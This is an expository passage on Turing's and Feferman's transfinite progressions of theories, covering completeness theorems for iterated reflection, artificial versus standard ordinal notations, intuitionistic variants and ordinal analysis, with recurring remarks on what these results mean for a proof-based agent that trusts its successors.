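- If some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, then 0 = 1 is also an axiom of PA*.

A program can list these axioms by alternately writing out an axiom of PA and testing one more even number. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program never finds a counterexample, and PA* has exactly the axioms of PA. But Con(PA*) is a statement about the description, and it implies more than Con(PA) does. If the conjecture were false, 0 = 1 would be an axiom and PA* would be inconsistent. PA can prove this from the description alone, so it also proves that if PA* is consistent, the conjecture is true. PA + Con(PA*) therefore proves the conjecture.

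In a progression, the description of PA is fixed. Each finite ordinal has only one notation in Kleene's O, so there is no freedom at the finite stages either. The first freedom comes at ω, where a notation contains a program. Turing's construction makes this program depend on the sentence. For Goldbach's conjecture, let d be the number 3·5^e, and let the program e do the following on input n:

- It tests the even numbers from 4 to 2n + 4.
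- If each is the sum of two primes, it outputs the notation for n.
- Otherwise it outputs 2^d.

The program refers to its own code through d, which standard results on self-reference allow. If the conjecture is true, e outputs 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and so on. Then d is a notation for ω, and 2^d is a notation for ω + 1. A counterexample would instead produce a stage that contains its own successor, and the proof of the conjecture in C(2^d) uses this:

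1. Suppose the conjecture is false. Then e(n) = 2^d from some n onwards.
2. C(d) is the union of C(e(0)), C(e(1)) and so on, so it contains C(2^d).
3. C(2^d) proves that C(d) is consistent, so C(d) proves this too.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, C(d) is inconsistent.
5. Hence, if C(d) is consistent, the conjecture is true. PA can carry out this whole argument.
6. C(2^d) contains PA and has Con(C(d)) as an axiom, so it proves the conjecture.

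The proof does not use the consistency statements for the finite stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Turing had to go to ω + 1 only because ω is the first stage at which an unusual description can be used. It also gives a version with PA*, which gets the same result in one step.

The six lines do not depend on the conjecture being true either. Frittaion points out that the theory at 2^d proves the sentence whether the sentence is true or false. Its truth affects only whether 2^d belongs to O. Since 2^d is a notation only if the sentence is true, recognising it as one is no easier than establishing the sentence.

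Pakhomov and colleagues note that no single notation works for all the true Π1 sentences. If one did, a program could decide whether any given program halts. It would run the given program while searching the theory at that notation for a proof that the program never halts, and either the run would end or the search would find a proof. But Turing showed that no program can decide this in every case.

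### Turing's conjecture and Feferman's refutation

Turing was mainly interested in what he called number-theoretic theorems, which amount to Π2 sentences. His progression used a form of local reflection slightly stronger than consistency, and he expected it to prove all true Π2 sentences but could not show that it did. Pakhomov and colleagues state the conjecture more broadly, for all true sentences of arithmetic. Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962, even for Π2 sentences.

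The argument relies on the ceiling on local reflection, the theory PA⁺, which consists of PA and the true Π1 sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that PA⁺ fails to prove some true Π2 sentence. The statement "PA⁺ proves φ" means that there is a proof of φ from PA and finitely many Π1 sentences such that, for every n, none of these sentences fails at n. This is a Σ2 statement. PA⁺ proves only truths, so if it proved every true Π2 sentence, "PA⁺ proves φ" would be a Σ2 definition of truth for Π2 sentences. Every Π2 property would then have a Σ2 definition, but some have none.

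Goodstein's theorem is one such Π2 sentence, and a single application of uniform reflection proves it. This suggests trying Turing's conjecture again with uniform reflection instead of local reflection.

### Feferman's theorem

Feferman proved that the revised conjecture holds. For every true sentence φ of arithmetic, there is a notation a in O such that T(a), the stage at a in the progression based on uniform reflection, proves φ. His construction keeps the ordinal that a denotes below ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

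The original proof is hard. Like Turing's, it uses descriptions of theories that are correct only if a certain sentence is true, but it nests many such descriptions. Pakhomov and colleagues found a much shorter proof in three steps. The first turns the sentence into an ordering that is well-founded exactly when the sentence is true. The second shows that, for proving sentences of arithmetic, induction along the ordering is as strong as assuming that the ordering is well-founded. The third shows that iterated reflection proves this induction.

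Their proof replaces notations in O with orderings that a program can compute. Let L be such an ordering that PA proves to be linear, meaning that any two different points are comparable. For each point a of L, the theory R(a) consists of PA plus uniform reflection for R(b) for every point b below a. If L has a lowest point, the theory at that point is PA. R(L) consists of PA plus uniform reflection for the theories at all points of L.

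### Turning a sentence into an ordering

The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, is an example. It is a Π2 sentence because it has the form "for every a, there is a p at or above a such that p and p + 2 are both prime". The task is to find a computable ordering that is a well-order (a linear order with no infinite descending sequence) exactly when the conjecture is true.

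The points of the ordering are pairs of numbers. The pair (a, k) is a point if no twin pair begins at any of the numbers from a to a + k, so each point records a stretch of unsuccessful search. Points with a smaller a come first. Among points with the same a, those with a larger k come first. For example, a search from 6 finds its first twin pair at 11 and 13, so the points that begin with 6 are, from lowest to highest,

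(6, 4), (6, 3), (6, 2), (6, 1), (6, 0).

If the conjecture is true, every search succeeds, so each a contributes a finite, possibly empty, block of points. The blocks follow one another in the order of the counting numbers, and the whole ordering has length ω. If the conjecture is false, some search never ends. Its block contains (a, 0), below it (a, 1), below that (a, 2), and so on without end, so the ordering is not a well-order.

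A program can compare any two points without knowing whether the conjecture is true. PA with induction along this ordering proves the conjecture. Such induction implies that every non-empty, arithmetically definable set of points has a lowest member. If no twin pair began at or after a, the block for a would be such a set with no lowest member.

Sentences with more quantifiers need more than a list of failed searches. To refute a sentence of the form "for every a there is a b such that for every c there is a d with…", one must give a particular a and, for every b, a particular c for which no d works. A complete refutation is thus an infinite table of answers. A program can generate all the finite beginnings of such tables and discard each one in which an error has been found. The remaining beginnings form a tree, each branching into its possible extensions. An infinite path through the tree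 is a complete refutation, so the sentence is true exactly when the tree has no infinite path.

The Kleene–Brouwer ordering then arranges the whole tree in a line. Each beginning is above all its extensions, and if two beginnings differ at some place, the one with the smaller number at the first such place is below the other. The ordering has an infinite descent exactly when the tree has an infinite path. The points of the twin prime example are ordered the same way, with longer searches below shorter ones.

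PA cannot express that an ordering is a well-order, because this is a claim about all sets of points and PA's variables range only over numbers. Pakhomov and colleagues use ACA₀, whose variables also range over sets of numbers and which assumes that every arithmetical formula defines such a set. ACA₀ proves that the sentence is true if and only if its ordering is a well-order. They also show that ACA₀ with the assumption that L is a well-order proves the same sentences of arithmetic as PA with induction along L for all arithmetical formulas. So PA with induction along a sentence's ordering always proves that sentence.

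### Getting induction from reflection

The remaining step is to derive induction along L from reflection. A formula φ is progressive if it holds at a point whenever it holds at all lower points. Let Ind(b) be the statement "if φ is progressive, then φ holds at every point below b". The lemma is that, for every formula φ, R(a) proves Ind(b) whenever b is below a.

If PA could prove that L is a well-order, a routine induction would prove the lemma. In the interesting cases it cannot, so the proof uses Löb's theorem instead. Let θ be the lemma, written as a sentence of arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, it is enough to show in PA that if PA proves θ, then θ is true.

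1. Suppose PA proves θ, and let b be below a.
2. By θ, PA proves that for every c below b, R(b) proves Ind(c).
3. R(a) contains PA and uniform reflection for R(b). So R(a) proves that for every c below b, Ind(c) is true.
4. If φ is progressive, Ind(c) says that φ holds at all points below c, and therefore φ also holds at c. By line 3, this applies to every c below b.
5. So R(a) proves Ind(b), which is what θ claims.

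Since PA can carry out this argument, PA proves θ by Löb's theorem, the same theorem that prevents an agent from trusting itself. PA proves only truths, so θ is true. Line 3 requires uniform reflection because line 4 uses Ind(c) for all c in a single statement, and local reflection would give it for only one c at a time.

The theorem now follows. Let φ be a true sentence, L its ordering, and t a new point above every point of L. By the lemma, R(t) proves induction below each point of L, and PA can verify that it does. Uniform reflection for R(t) turns this into induction along the whole of L, and with that induction PA proves φ. Hence iterating reflection along L with t added proves φ. Because φ is true, L is a well-order, and so is L with t added.

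As with Turing's construction, the derivation would also work for a false sentence. The ordering would then contain an infinite descent, and reflection along it would prove a falsehood.

### How far up the proofs lie

The twin prime ordering has length ω, or ω + 1 with the extra point, which is far less than Feferman's bound. Pakhomov and colleagues show that the bound can be similarly reduced for every sentence. They use a 1990 theorem of Christopher Ash and Julia Knight, which supplies a computable ordering for each Π(2n+1) sentence. The ordering has length ω^n if the sentence is true. If the sentence is false, the ordering is a copy of ω^n followed by infinitely many more copies, arranged like the rational numbers.

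The construction begins with an ordering that no program can compute. It consists of a single point if the sentence is true, and of that point followed by a copy of the rationals if the sentence is false. Replacing every point with a copy of ω lowers the ordering's complexity by two levels of quantifiers, and after n replacements a program can compute it.

Every true Π(2n+1) sentence therefore has a proof by reflection along a computable ordering of length ω^n + 1. The corresponding bound for notations in O is ω^(n+1) + 1.

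| True sentences | Length of a computable ordering | Ordinal of a notation in O |
|---|---|---|
| Π1 | 2 | ω + 1 |
| Π3 | ω + 1 | ω² + 1 |
| Π5 | ω² + 1 | ω³ + 1 |
| Π(2n+1) | ω^n + 1 | ω^(n+1) + 1 |

Every Π2 sentence is also a Π3 sentence, so the second row covers the twin prime conjecture. The first row agrees with Turing's result for O. Finite orderings suffice in the other column because computable orderings, unlike O, allow unusual descriptions even at finite lengths, as in the example of PA*. Notations in O also carry more information than points in a computable ordering. A program can tell whether a notation stands for a successor or a limit, but it cannot always tell which a point is. The proof supplies the missing information by again replacing each point with a copy of ω, which raises the exponent by one.

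The bounds for computable orderings are exact when n is at least 1. Pakhomov and colleagues prove that for each such n there is a true Π(2n) sentence that no iteration of reflection along a computable ordering of length ω^n or less can prove. Their argument resembles the refutation of Turing's conjecture. Let L be one of these orderings. For an ordinal α below ω^n, the statement that the part of L below a given point has length at most α is Σ(2n). Given the true statements of this form, reflection along the standard expressions for ordinals can imitate reflection along L. So everything provable by reflection along these orderings is provable in a single theory, which combines reflection along the standard expressions up to ω^n with all true Σ(2n) sentences. "This theory proves φ" is a Σ(2n) statement, and since the theory proves only truths, it cannot prove every true Π(2n) sentence.

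For notations in O, every true sentence has a proof at some ordinal below ω^ω, and no smaller bound works for all true sentences. Pakhomov and colleagues suspect that ω^(n+1) + 1 is also the exact bound for each separate class, but have not proved it.

These ordinals are small. PA itself proves induction up to the standard expression for ω^ω, which lies far below ε0. The strength comes from the choice of description, and the length of the ordering is a poor guide to how difficult a sentence is. If ZFC is consistent, then Con(ZFC) is a true Π1 sentence, and some notation for ω + 1 yields a proof of it over PA. Turing had considered ranking theorems by "depth", meaning the ordinal their proofs require. Pakhomov and colleagues call Feferman's theorem a negative result for this idea, because the bound means that the least ordinal among all notations cannot measure a sentence's strength.

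### Reflection without the law of excluded middle

The same paper contains a second proof of Feferman's theorem that shows what uniform reflection contributes. It starts from a 1956 result by Kurt Schütte about the ω-rule, which allows one to conclude "for all x, φ(x)" from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. Schütte searched backwards from a sentence for a proof that uses the rule. At "for all x" the search splits into one branch for each number, and at "there exists an x" it tries 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn. A branch ends when it reaches a simple truth such as 2 + 2 = 4. If the sentence is true, every branch ends, and the resulting tree is a proof.

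Uniform reflection takes the place of the ω-rule. If an earlier stage proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, and PA can verify that it does, then one application of uniform reflection gives "for all x, φ(x)". The search tree, arranged in a line, provides the ordering for the iteration. Pakhomov and colleagues consider this version more informative than the one with tables of answers, because its ordering comes from a search for a proof.

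Frittaion examines the case where the underlying logic is intuitionistic. Heyting arithmetic (HA) has the same axioms about numbers as PA but does not assume the law of excluded middle, that every sentence is either true or false. Iterating consistency or local reflection over HA yields just what follows from HA and the true Π1 sentences, as it does over PA. Iterating uniform reflection over HA, however, gives exactly the sentences provable in HA with the recursive ω-rule, a result that Albert Dragalin stated in 1969 and Frittaion proves in a new way. The recursive ω-rule is the ω-rule with the added condition that a program must produce the proof of φ(n) from n.

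Over PA, the recursive ω-rule proves every true sentence, and Feferman's original proof relied on this fact. Over HA it does not, because it proves only realizable sentences. Roughly, a sentence is realizable if a program can compute the evidence for it. For "there exists an x" the program must find such an x, and for "A or B" it must decide which of the two holds.

For example, no stage above HA proves the sentence "every program either halts or does not halt", because a program that realized this sentence would solve the halting problem. For each particular program, some stage proves that it halts or does not halt. But no algorithm can find these proofs for every program, so neither the recursive ω-rule nor uniform reflection can combine them into the general statement.

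The gap concerns only what "or" and "there exists" mean. Iterated uniform reflection over HA proves every true sentence that contains neither. It also proves every truth of ordinary arithmetic once "there exists an x such that φ(x)" is translated as "it is not the case that φ(x) fails for all x" and "or" is translated similarly. Even so, it does not prove every realizable truth. Frittaion gives as a counterexample Markov's principle, which is that if a mechanical search cannot go on for ever without success, then it succeeds.

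Feferman's completeness theorem therefore depends on classical logic as well as on reflection. This matters to an agent that has to find a good action, not just know that one exists. If a stage above PA proves that in every situation there is an action that never leads to harm, there may still be no program that finds these actions. If a stage above HA at a genuine notation proves the same sentence, a program can find them. An agent that wants a guarantee that such a program exists must give up the claim that the progression reaches every truth.

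### What the right notation would give an agent

The classical agent described earlier performs an action b only when it has proved b → G, where G is the statement that the goal comes about. If b → G is a true sentence of arithmetic that is unprovable in PA, then by Feferman's theorem some notation a gives the agent a theory T(a) in which it can prove b → G and act. One notation can cover infinitely many situations if a single sentence describes them all. For example, if the sentence "for every observation, this program's choice is at least as good as the default" is true, the right notation lets the agent approve the program for every observation at once.

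The agent could also come to trust much stronger successors. If U is any sound theory whose axioms a program can list, every instance of uniform reflection for U, RFN(U), is a true sentence of arithmetic. The constructions in the completeness proof are mechanical, so a program can turn these instances one after another into notations. Frittaion's paper describes a way of adding notations together so that the theory at their limit contains the theories at all of them. Adding these notations in that way gives one notation, for an ordinal no greater than ω^ω, whose theory proves every instance of RFN(U), so an agent at that stage of the progression trusts U.

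This holds even if U lies outside the progression. If all the arithmetical theorems of ZFC are true, an agent using some stage above PA would trust ZFC about arithmetic. Designers who had the right notation could therefore start the first agent above any sound theory they wanted its successors to use, though trust would still run downward.

The constructions also turn each arithmetical sentence into a number that belongs to O exactly when the sentence is true. A device that could determine whether any given number belongs to O could therefore settle every question of arithmetic. This fits Turing's aim. He knew that no purely mechanical system could be complete, and he hoped to confine the non-mechanical steps to the single task of recognising which formulas represent ordinals.

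However, an agent cannot move to a higher stage on its own. An agent that reasons in PA cannot prove that a higher stage is sound, so it needs a notation from its designers or some other source that it accepts without proof. With a steady supply of notations, a line of agents need never stop at stage 0, because an agent that reached it could receive a new notation and begin another descent.

A path through O has one notation for each computable ordinal, with each notation lying below the later ones. Walsh reports a further result of Feferman's, that some paths are complete, meaning that the theories along such a path together prove every true sentence of arithmetic. But Feferman and Clifford Spector showed that other paths miss even some true Π1 sentences, as Franzen (2003) points out in *Consistency of formal systems*.

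No program can generate a complete path. Even a definition of one in the language of arithmetic would yield a definition of arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. A source of notations would therefore need knowledge that no mechanical procedure can provide. If it mistakenly supplied the number that Turing's construction produces from a false Π1 sentence, the agent's theory would be inconsistent, and the agent could prove that every action achieves its goal.

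## The objection that the notation carries the answer, and the reply from standard notations

The constructions behind the completeness theorems produce a genuine notation only if the sentence they start from is true. To know that the notation is genuine, one must first know that the sentence is true, and then one no longer needs the notation to establish the sentence.

Turing raised this objection himself. After proving that every true Π1 sentence follows at some notation for ω + 1, he wrote, "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value." His example was Fermat's last theorem, then unproved. If it is true, his method yields a proof of it, but anyone who accepts the proof must accept that a certain formula represents an ordinal, and accepting that already assumes the theorem.

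Turing also built a deliberately trivial system to show that completeness alone means little. For each sentence of a certain class, he constructed a formula that defines an ordering of length ω if the sentence is true and defines no ordering otherwise. The system's only rule is to accept a sentence when given its formula. The system is complete, and it makes no mistakes as long as its users supply only formulas that define well-orderings, but it contains no reasoning. Turing concluded that any objection to such a system must concern something subtler than incompleteness. He had hoped to work with large ordinals in a simple notation, but the proof used small ordinals in a complex and artificial one.

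Feferman's theorem is much harder to prove but faces the same objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that recognising the required notation is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true. Walsh notes that Feferman stressed that his result has limited significance for what people can come to know.

The strength of the objection depends on whether one must know the sentence before one can know that the notation is good. Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, discusses a related theorem of Kreisel, Shoenfield and Wang, which states that for any consistent theory, induction along a suitable computable well-ordering proves the theory's consistency. He holds that nobody could recognise the induction as valid without knowing the sentence that the ordering encodes. *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* makes the weaker claim that presumably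 nobody would. The weaker claim is right, because somebody could learn from a reliable teacher that the ordering is well-founded and then deduce the sentence. But the teacher's knowledge already implied the sentence by a routine proof, and the teacher could have passed on the sentence instead, so the notation saves no work whether one learns the sentence before or after learning that the notation is good.

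The same applies to designers who want their agent to trust a strong theory U. They could look for a notation whose theory proves every instance of RFN(U), but if they know enough to vouch for that notation, they also know enough to add RFN(U) to PA directly. In *Re: Progressions of theories*, Franzén (2003) concludes more generally that a theory in a progression expresses part of our mathematical knowledge if we know that its index is a notation. He does not see how the completeness theorems could help in discussing what we can know.

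### Why membership in O is harder than arithmetical truth

Turing had hoped to confine the non-mechanical steps of mathematics to recognising ordinals, but recognising them is harder than deciding every sentence of arithmetic.

The comparison requires statements about sets of numbers. A Π¹₁ statement has the form "for every set X of natural numbers, …", where all further quantifiers range over numbers. A Σ¹₁ statement has the same form but begins with "there exists a set X". Membership in O is Π¹₁, because a number belongs to O exactly when it belongs to every set that is closed under Kleene's three ways of forming notations. O is also Π¹₁-complete, which means that for any Π¹₁ property of numbers, a program can convert each number n into a number that belongs to O exactly when n has the property.

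Arithmetical truth is simpler. Only one set of arithmetical sentences obeys the usual rules for truth, such as containing "A and B" exactly when it contains both A and B, and that is the set of truths. We can therefore define the truth of φ either as "every set that obeys these rules contains φ", which is Π¹₁, or as "some set that obeys these rules contains φ", which is Σ¹₁. Anything a program could decide with access to all the arithmetical truths also has both kinds of definition.

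O has no Σ¹₁ definition. If it had one, then by Π¹₁-completeness every Π¹₁ set would have one. Let S be the set of numbers n such that the n-th Σ¹₁ formula is false of n. S is Π¹₁, but no Σ¹₁ formula defines it, because for every n, exactly one of S and the set defined by the n-th formula contains n. So even a program that could look up the truth value of every arithmetical sentence could not decide membership in O.

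The philosopher Stewart Shapiro concluded from Feferman's theorem that a person able to decide membership in O could determine the truth of every arithmetical sentence. Franzén replies that this is correct but does not need the theorem, because logicians already knew that O is Π¹₁-complete. *Truth and Turing*, an essay on Turing's dissertation, similarly argues that the insight Turing's theorem seems to offer is illusory, because the argument draws on the complexity of O. All the difficulty lies in checking that a number is a notation. Given a genuine notation, a program can list every notation below it.

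The completeness theorem uses only notations for ordinals below ω^ω, so nobody needs to decide the whole of O. This makes the task slightly easier. For each n, "a is a notation for an ordinal below ω^n" is a statement of arithmetic, so a device that could decide every statement of arithmetic could check it. Recognizing these notations is therefore exactly as hard as deciding arithmetical truth.

### Complete and incomplete paths

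Feferman showed that uniform reflection proves every arithmetical truth along some paths through O. The designers might fix one of these paths in advance instead of judging notations one by one. Walsh adds that no such path has a Σ¹₁ definition, so identifying one is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths. In fact, no path through O has a Σ¹₁ definition, even if reflection along it misses some arithmetical truths. By a theorem of Spector, the ordinals denoted by any Σ¹₁ set of notations all lie below some computable ordinal, but a path includes a notation for every computable ordinal.

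The simplest definition that a path can have is therefore Π¹₁. Feferman and Spector proved in *Incompleteness along paths in progressions of theories* (1962) that paths with such definitions exist. They also proved that, in every progression that meets certain natural conditions, all of these paths are incomplete, meaning that some true Π1 sentence is unprovable along each one.

The idea of their proof gives more, as Kreisel (1972), in *Which number theoretic problems can be solved in recursive progressions on Π¹₁-paths through O?*, observed. Suppose that the theories along a Π¹₁ path between them decide every one of the sentences A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. Then a program can decide them too. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

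1. For each n, let f(n) be the lowest notation on the path whose theory proves A(n) or its negation.
2. Since the path is Π¹₁, so is the relation f(n) = a. Its negation is also Π¹₁, because f(n) differs from a exactly when f(n) equals some other number. So f(n) = a has a Σ¹₁ definition as well.
3. The values of f therefore form a Σ¹₁ set of notations. By Spector's theorem, they all lie below some notation b on the path.
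4. The theory T(b) decides every A(n). A program can list the theorems of T(b) until A(n) or its negation appears.

Let A(n) be "program n never halts". No program can decide all these sentences, so the theories along the path leave at least one undecided. If a program halts, PA proves that it halts, so the undecided sentence is a true Π1 sentence that no theory along the path proves.

Franzén stresses that this result is general, since it needs only the existence of Π¹₁ paths and does not depend on how the theories describe their axioms. The completeness theorems, by contrast, depend entirely on unusual descriptions of axioms. So even if the designers found a criterion for acceptable notations that was no more complex than the definition of O and picked out a single path, the theories along that path would still fail to prove some facts about which programs run for ever.

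### What a wrong notation does

The lemma behind the short completeness proof shows that the theory R(a), at a point a of an ordering L, proves induction up to each point b below a. The proof of the lemma does not require L to be a well-order, so the lemma still applies if the designers choose an index that is not well-founded.

Suppose that L contains an endless descent d₀, d₁, d₂, …, each point below the one before, and that an arithmetical formula defines the set of these points. We apply the lemma to the formula φ(x), "x is not in the descent".

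1. φ is progressive, which means that it holds at a point whenever it holds at all lower points. If φ fails at a point, that point is some dₙ, and then φ also fails at the lower point dₙ₊₁.
2. By the lemma, R(d₀) proves "if φ is progressive, then φ holds at every point below d₁".
3. This sentence is false. φ is progressive, but d₂ is below d₁ and φ fails there.

So R(d₀) proves a false instance of induction, as does the theory at every other point of the descent and at every point above any of these. In effect, these theories prove that the descent ends.

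The ordering for the twin prime conjecture shows what this could mean in practice. Suppose the conjecture is false and no pair of twin primes begins at or after some number a. The designers are convinced the conjecture is true and give their agent a theory obtained by iterating reflection along this ordering. The theory proves that a pair begins at or after a. If the agent's goal is to close a valve, it may approve a program that searches for such a pair before closing the valve. The search never ends, so the valve stays open.

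Turing's construction yields an inconsistent theory when applied to a false Π1 sentence, but the theory in this example may well be consistent. ZFC together with the twin prime conjecture proves that the ordering is well-founded and hence that the theory is sound, so the theory is consistent unless ZFC refutes the conjecture. In that case, an agent that tested its axioms by looking for a contradiction would never notice the mistake. It could also build an endless line of successors that share its false belief about twin primes, because the indices (a, 0), (a, 1), (a, 2) and so on descend forever and each theory trusts the next.

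An agent that reasons in a sound theory cannot reach this position by proof, because uniform reflection for an unsound theory has false instances and a sound theory proves no falsehoods. The mistake must come from the first notation or from a later one that the agent accepts without proof.

The derivation assumed that the descent is arithmetically definable, and it needs some such assumption. If R(a) proves a falsehood, then so does some R(b) with b below a, since R(a) consists of PA and reflection for the lower theories. Repeating this step gives a descent that a program could trace if it were given all arithmetical truths. Some computable orderings contain endless descents, but none that such a program could trace. Every theory along these orderings is sound, although the orderings are not well-orders. Membership in O is therefore a stronger condition than soundness requires, but the weaker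 one is no easier to check by machine.

### Why the ordinal alone cannot measure strength

The reply gives up completeness and returns to another of Turing's ideas, which was to rank theorems by depth, meaning the ordinal needed to prove them. Depth would be well defined if the theory at a notation depended only on the ordinal that the notation stands for. Turing called a system with this property invariant, and he proved that a system cannot be invariant if it always proves more at larger ordinals.

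Take a Π2 sentence of the form "for every m, search number m succeeds". Suppose a program carries out the searches in order from search 0 and prints a notation for ω·m + n when it reaches step n of search m. The ordinals increase as the program runs. If every search succeeds, their limit is ω². If search m is the first that never ends, their limit is ω·(m + 1). Either way, the program defines a genuine notation, and one can write it down without knowing which case holds.

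Suppose the system is invariant and some sentence B is provable at ω² + 1 but not at ω² or below. Then the theory one step above the limit just described proves B if and only if the Π2 sentence is true. A program could therefore list exactly the true Π2 sentences by searching for these proofs in parallel. This is impossible, so the system is not invariant. Unlike the completeness proofs, this argument never uses a number outside O, so it shows that even among genuine notations, the length of an ordering does not determine what its theory proves.

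Turing also saw that depth makes sense again if one fixes a single notation for a large ordinal and uses only the notations below it. But the theory at the top contains all the others, and a program can list its axioms, so by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem some true sentences have no depth.

Franzén (2004), in *Transfinite Progressions*, distinguishes the approach of Turing and Feferman, which chooses paths through a set of notations, from that of Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev, which starts from one well-behaved ordering. He associates the first with philosophical questions about mathematical knowledge and the second with precise results about strength. The well-behaved orderings are those that logicians write down with no particular sentence in mind, such as the expressions built from ω, addition and powers for the ordinals below ε0.

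### The first rounds of uniform reflection

The smallest useful starting point is elementary arithmetic, EA, which has addition, multiplication and exponentiation but allows induction only for Δ0 formulas. Frittaion (2022), in *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic*, gives two benchmark results:

- EA + RFN(EA) = PA.
- PA + RFN(PA) = PA + induction up to ε0.

The first round produces ordinary induction for all formulas. Let φ be any formula, and let χ(n) be the statement "if φ(0) holds, and φ(x) always implies φ(x + 1), then φ(n) holds". For each particular n, EA proves χ(n) by going from φ(0) to φ(1), then to φ(2), and so on up to φ(n). EA also proves that such a proof exists for every n. Uniform reflection turns "for every n, EA proves χ(n)" into "for every n, χ(n)", which is induction for φ. Conversely, PA proves RFN(EA) because EA is finitely axiomatised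 and PA can prove each of its finitely axiomatised parts sound.

The next round works the same way, but it uses Gentzen's proofs of induction up to each ordinal below ε0 instead of the chain from φ(0) to φ(n). The result is induction up to ε0 itself.

*A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) credits this result to Kreisel and Azriel Lévy and shows how much of it can still be proved by weaker means. Let ψ(α) be a Π1 formula with no other free variable. Suppose that ψ is progressive but fails at some α below ε0. Then ¬ψ(α) is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it. PA also proves induction up to α for ψ, and therefore proves that ψ is not progressive. This last statement is a Σ2 sentence, and local reflection for it alone implies that it is true, which contradicts the supposition. Hence ψ satisfies induction up to ε0.

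The argument fails if ψ has a second variable, because the sentence about progressiveness then changes with the value of that variable. Goodstein's theorem uses a second variable for the starting number of the sequence, so proving it requires uniform reflection.

Induction up to ε0 carries PA further than ε0. Gentzen's method leads from induction up to α, for all formulas, to induction up to ω^α. Applied to ε0 it gains nothing, since ω^ε0 = ε0. But PA can easily extend the induction by one step to ε0 + 1, and from there the method leads to ω^(ε0+1), then to ω raised to that power, and so on. These ordinals approach ε1. The pattern then repeats along the standard notations:

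| Stage | What the new axioms amount to | Induction up to every ordinal below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (PA) | ε0 |
| 1 | induction up to ε0 | ε1 |
| 2 | induction up to ε1 | ε2 |
| ω | nothing beyond the finite stages | ε_ω |
| ω + 1 | induction up to ε_ω | ε_(ω+1) |

In general, α rounds of uniform reflection over PA give induction up to each ordinal below ε_α, but not up to ε_α itself.

The table also shows that standard notations have no answers hidden in them. If ZFC is consistent, Turing's method gives an artificial notation for ω + 1 at which the theory proves that ZFC is consistent, but the theory at the standard notation for ω + 1 does not prove this. ZFC proves that the standard notation is well-founded and that the theory there is sound. If that theory proved the consistency of ZFC, then ZFC would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

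### Counting rounds of consistency

The method can also measure a given theory by the number of rounds needed to match it. Walsh describes a version that Beklemishev built on Schmerl's work. It starts from EA⁺, which is EA plus the axiom that towers of exponents of any height exist, and iterates the consistency statement Con along a standard notation. The Π1 ordinal of a theory is the least upper bound of the stages that the theory contains. For PA this ordinal is ε0, and the Π1 theorems of PA are exactly those provable at the stages below ε0.

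The calculation uses a formula of Schmerl's that trades strong reflection for longer iteration. In its simplest case, α rounds of reflection for Π(n+1) sentences prove the same Πn sentences as ω^α rounds of reflection for Πn sentences. Reflection for Π1 sentences is the same as consistency. So, as far as Π1 theorems are concerned:

- One round for Π2 sentences equals ω rounds of consistency.
- One round for Π3 sentences equals ω rounds for Π2 sentences, and so ω^ω rounds of consistency.
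- One round for Π4 sentences equals ω^(ω^ω) rounds of consistency.

Adding one round of reflection for all these classes together to EA gives PA (EA + RFN(EA) = PA). The first ordinal beyond all these towers of ω's is ε0.

The measure also distinguishes theories that are close in strength. Walsh gives PA + Con(PA) the value ε0·2. The added axiom takes the theory past all the stages below ε0 at once, and the resources of PA then take it through another ε0 rounds. A round of uniform reflection raises the bound much further, from ε0 to ε1, which is greater than ε0·2, ε0² and even ε0^ε0.

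This is close to what Turing wanted from depth, but it works only for theories whose Π1 theorems match those proved after some number of rounds. Walsh observes that the theories mathematicians use in practice seem to have this property, but that theories in general do not. One can construct a theory without it by adding to PA a suitable true Π1 sentence built by self-reference.

### A measure that does not depend on the notation

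Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, found a setting in which the strength of the iterated theory doesn't depend on the notation. They iterate reflection for Π¹₁ sentences over ACA₀ and its extensions. They measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, the least upper bound of the lengths of the simply computable orderings that it proves well-founded. ACA₀ has the ordinal ε₀, and after α rounds of reflection the ordinal is ε_α for any notation for α.

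The indexing agrees with the table for PA. The result is consistent with Turing's proof that no such system is invariant, because Pakhomov and Walsh measure something coarser than the set of theorems. Walsh notes that adding true Σ¹₁ sentences to a theory leaves its proof-theoretic ordinal unchanged. Every true sentence of arithmetic counts as Σ¹₁, since putting "there exists a set X" in front of it does not change its meaning. An artificial notation can still add such sentences to a theory, but they do not affect the measure.

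This coarseness is a real limitation for an agent. Two theories with the ordinal ε1 may differ in which arithmetical goals they can prove achievable, because one has an axiom that encodes Goldbach's conjecture and the other does not. The ordinal does determine how long the orderings are that a theory can prove to be well-ordered. The arithmetical results of Schmerl and Beklemishev are more informative about goals, but they hold only relative to a notation chosen in advance.

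### The missing definition of a natural notation

The reply therefore depends on telling standard notations from artificial ones. Logicians agree in practice about which are which, but nobody has found a definition. Walsh calls this the canonicity problem and traces it to Turing.

A notation can carry the answer even if its ordinal is small and it is easy to compute with. Kreisel showed that, for any consistent theory T, induction along a sufficiently odd presentation of ω proves that T is consistent. The presentation keeps the natural numbers in their usual order as long as none of them codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If some number c is the first to code such a proof, c and all later numbers go at the end, in reverse order. To compare two numbers, a program only has to check the numbers up to the smaller one. Since T is consistent, the ordering is in fact 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If T were inconsistent,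 the numbers from c onwards would form an infinite descent. Induction along the ordering rules out such a descent, so it proves that T is consistent. With ZFC as T, induction along an ordering of length ω thus appears to do more than induction along the standard notation for ε0.

Beklemishev showed that presentations can also mislead in the other direction. For every theory T, every computable ordinal, however large, has a presentation along which induction, combined with finitary methods, fails to prove T consistent. "The least ordinal whose induction proves T consistent" is therefore not meaningful until one chooses a notation.

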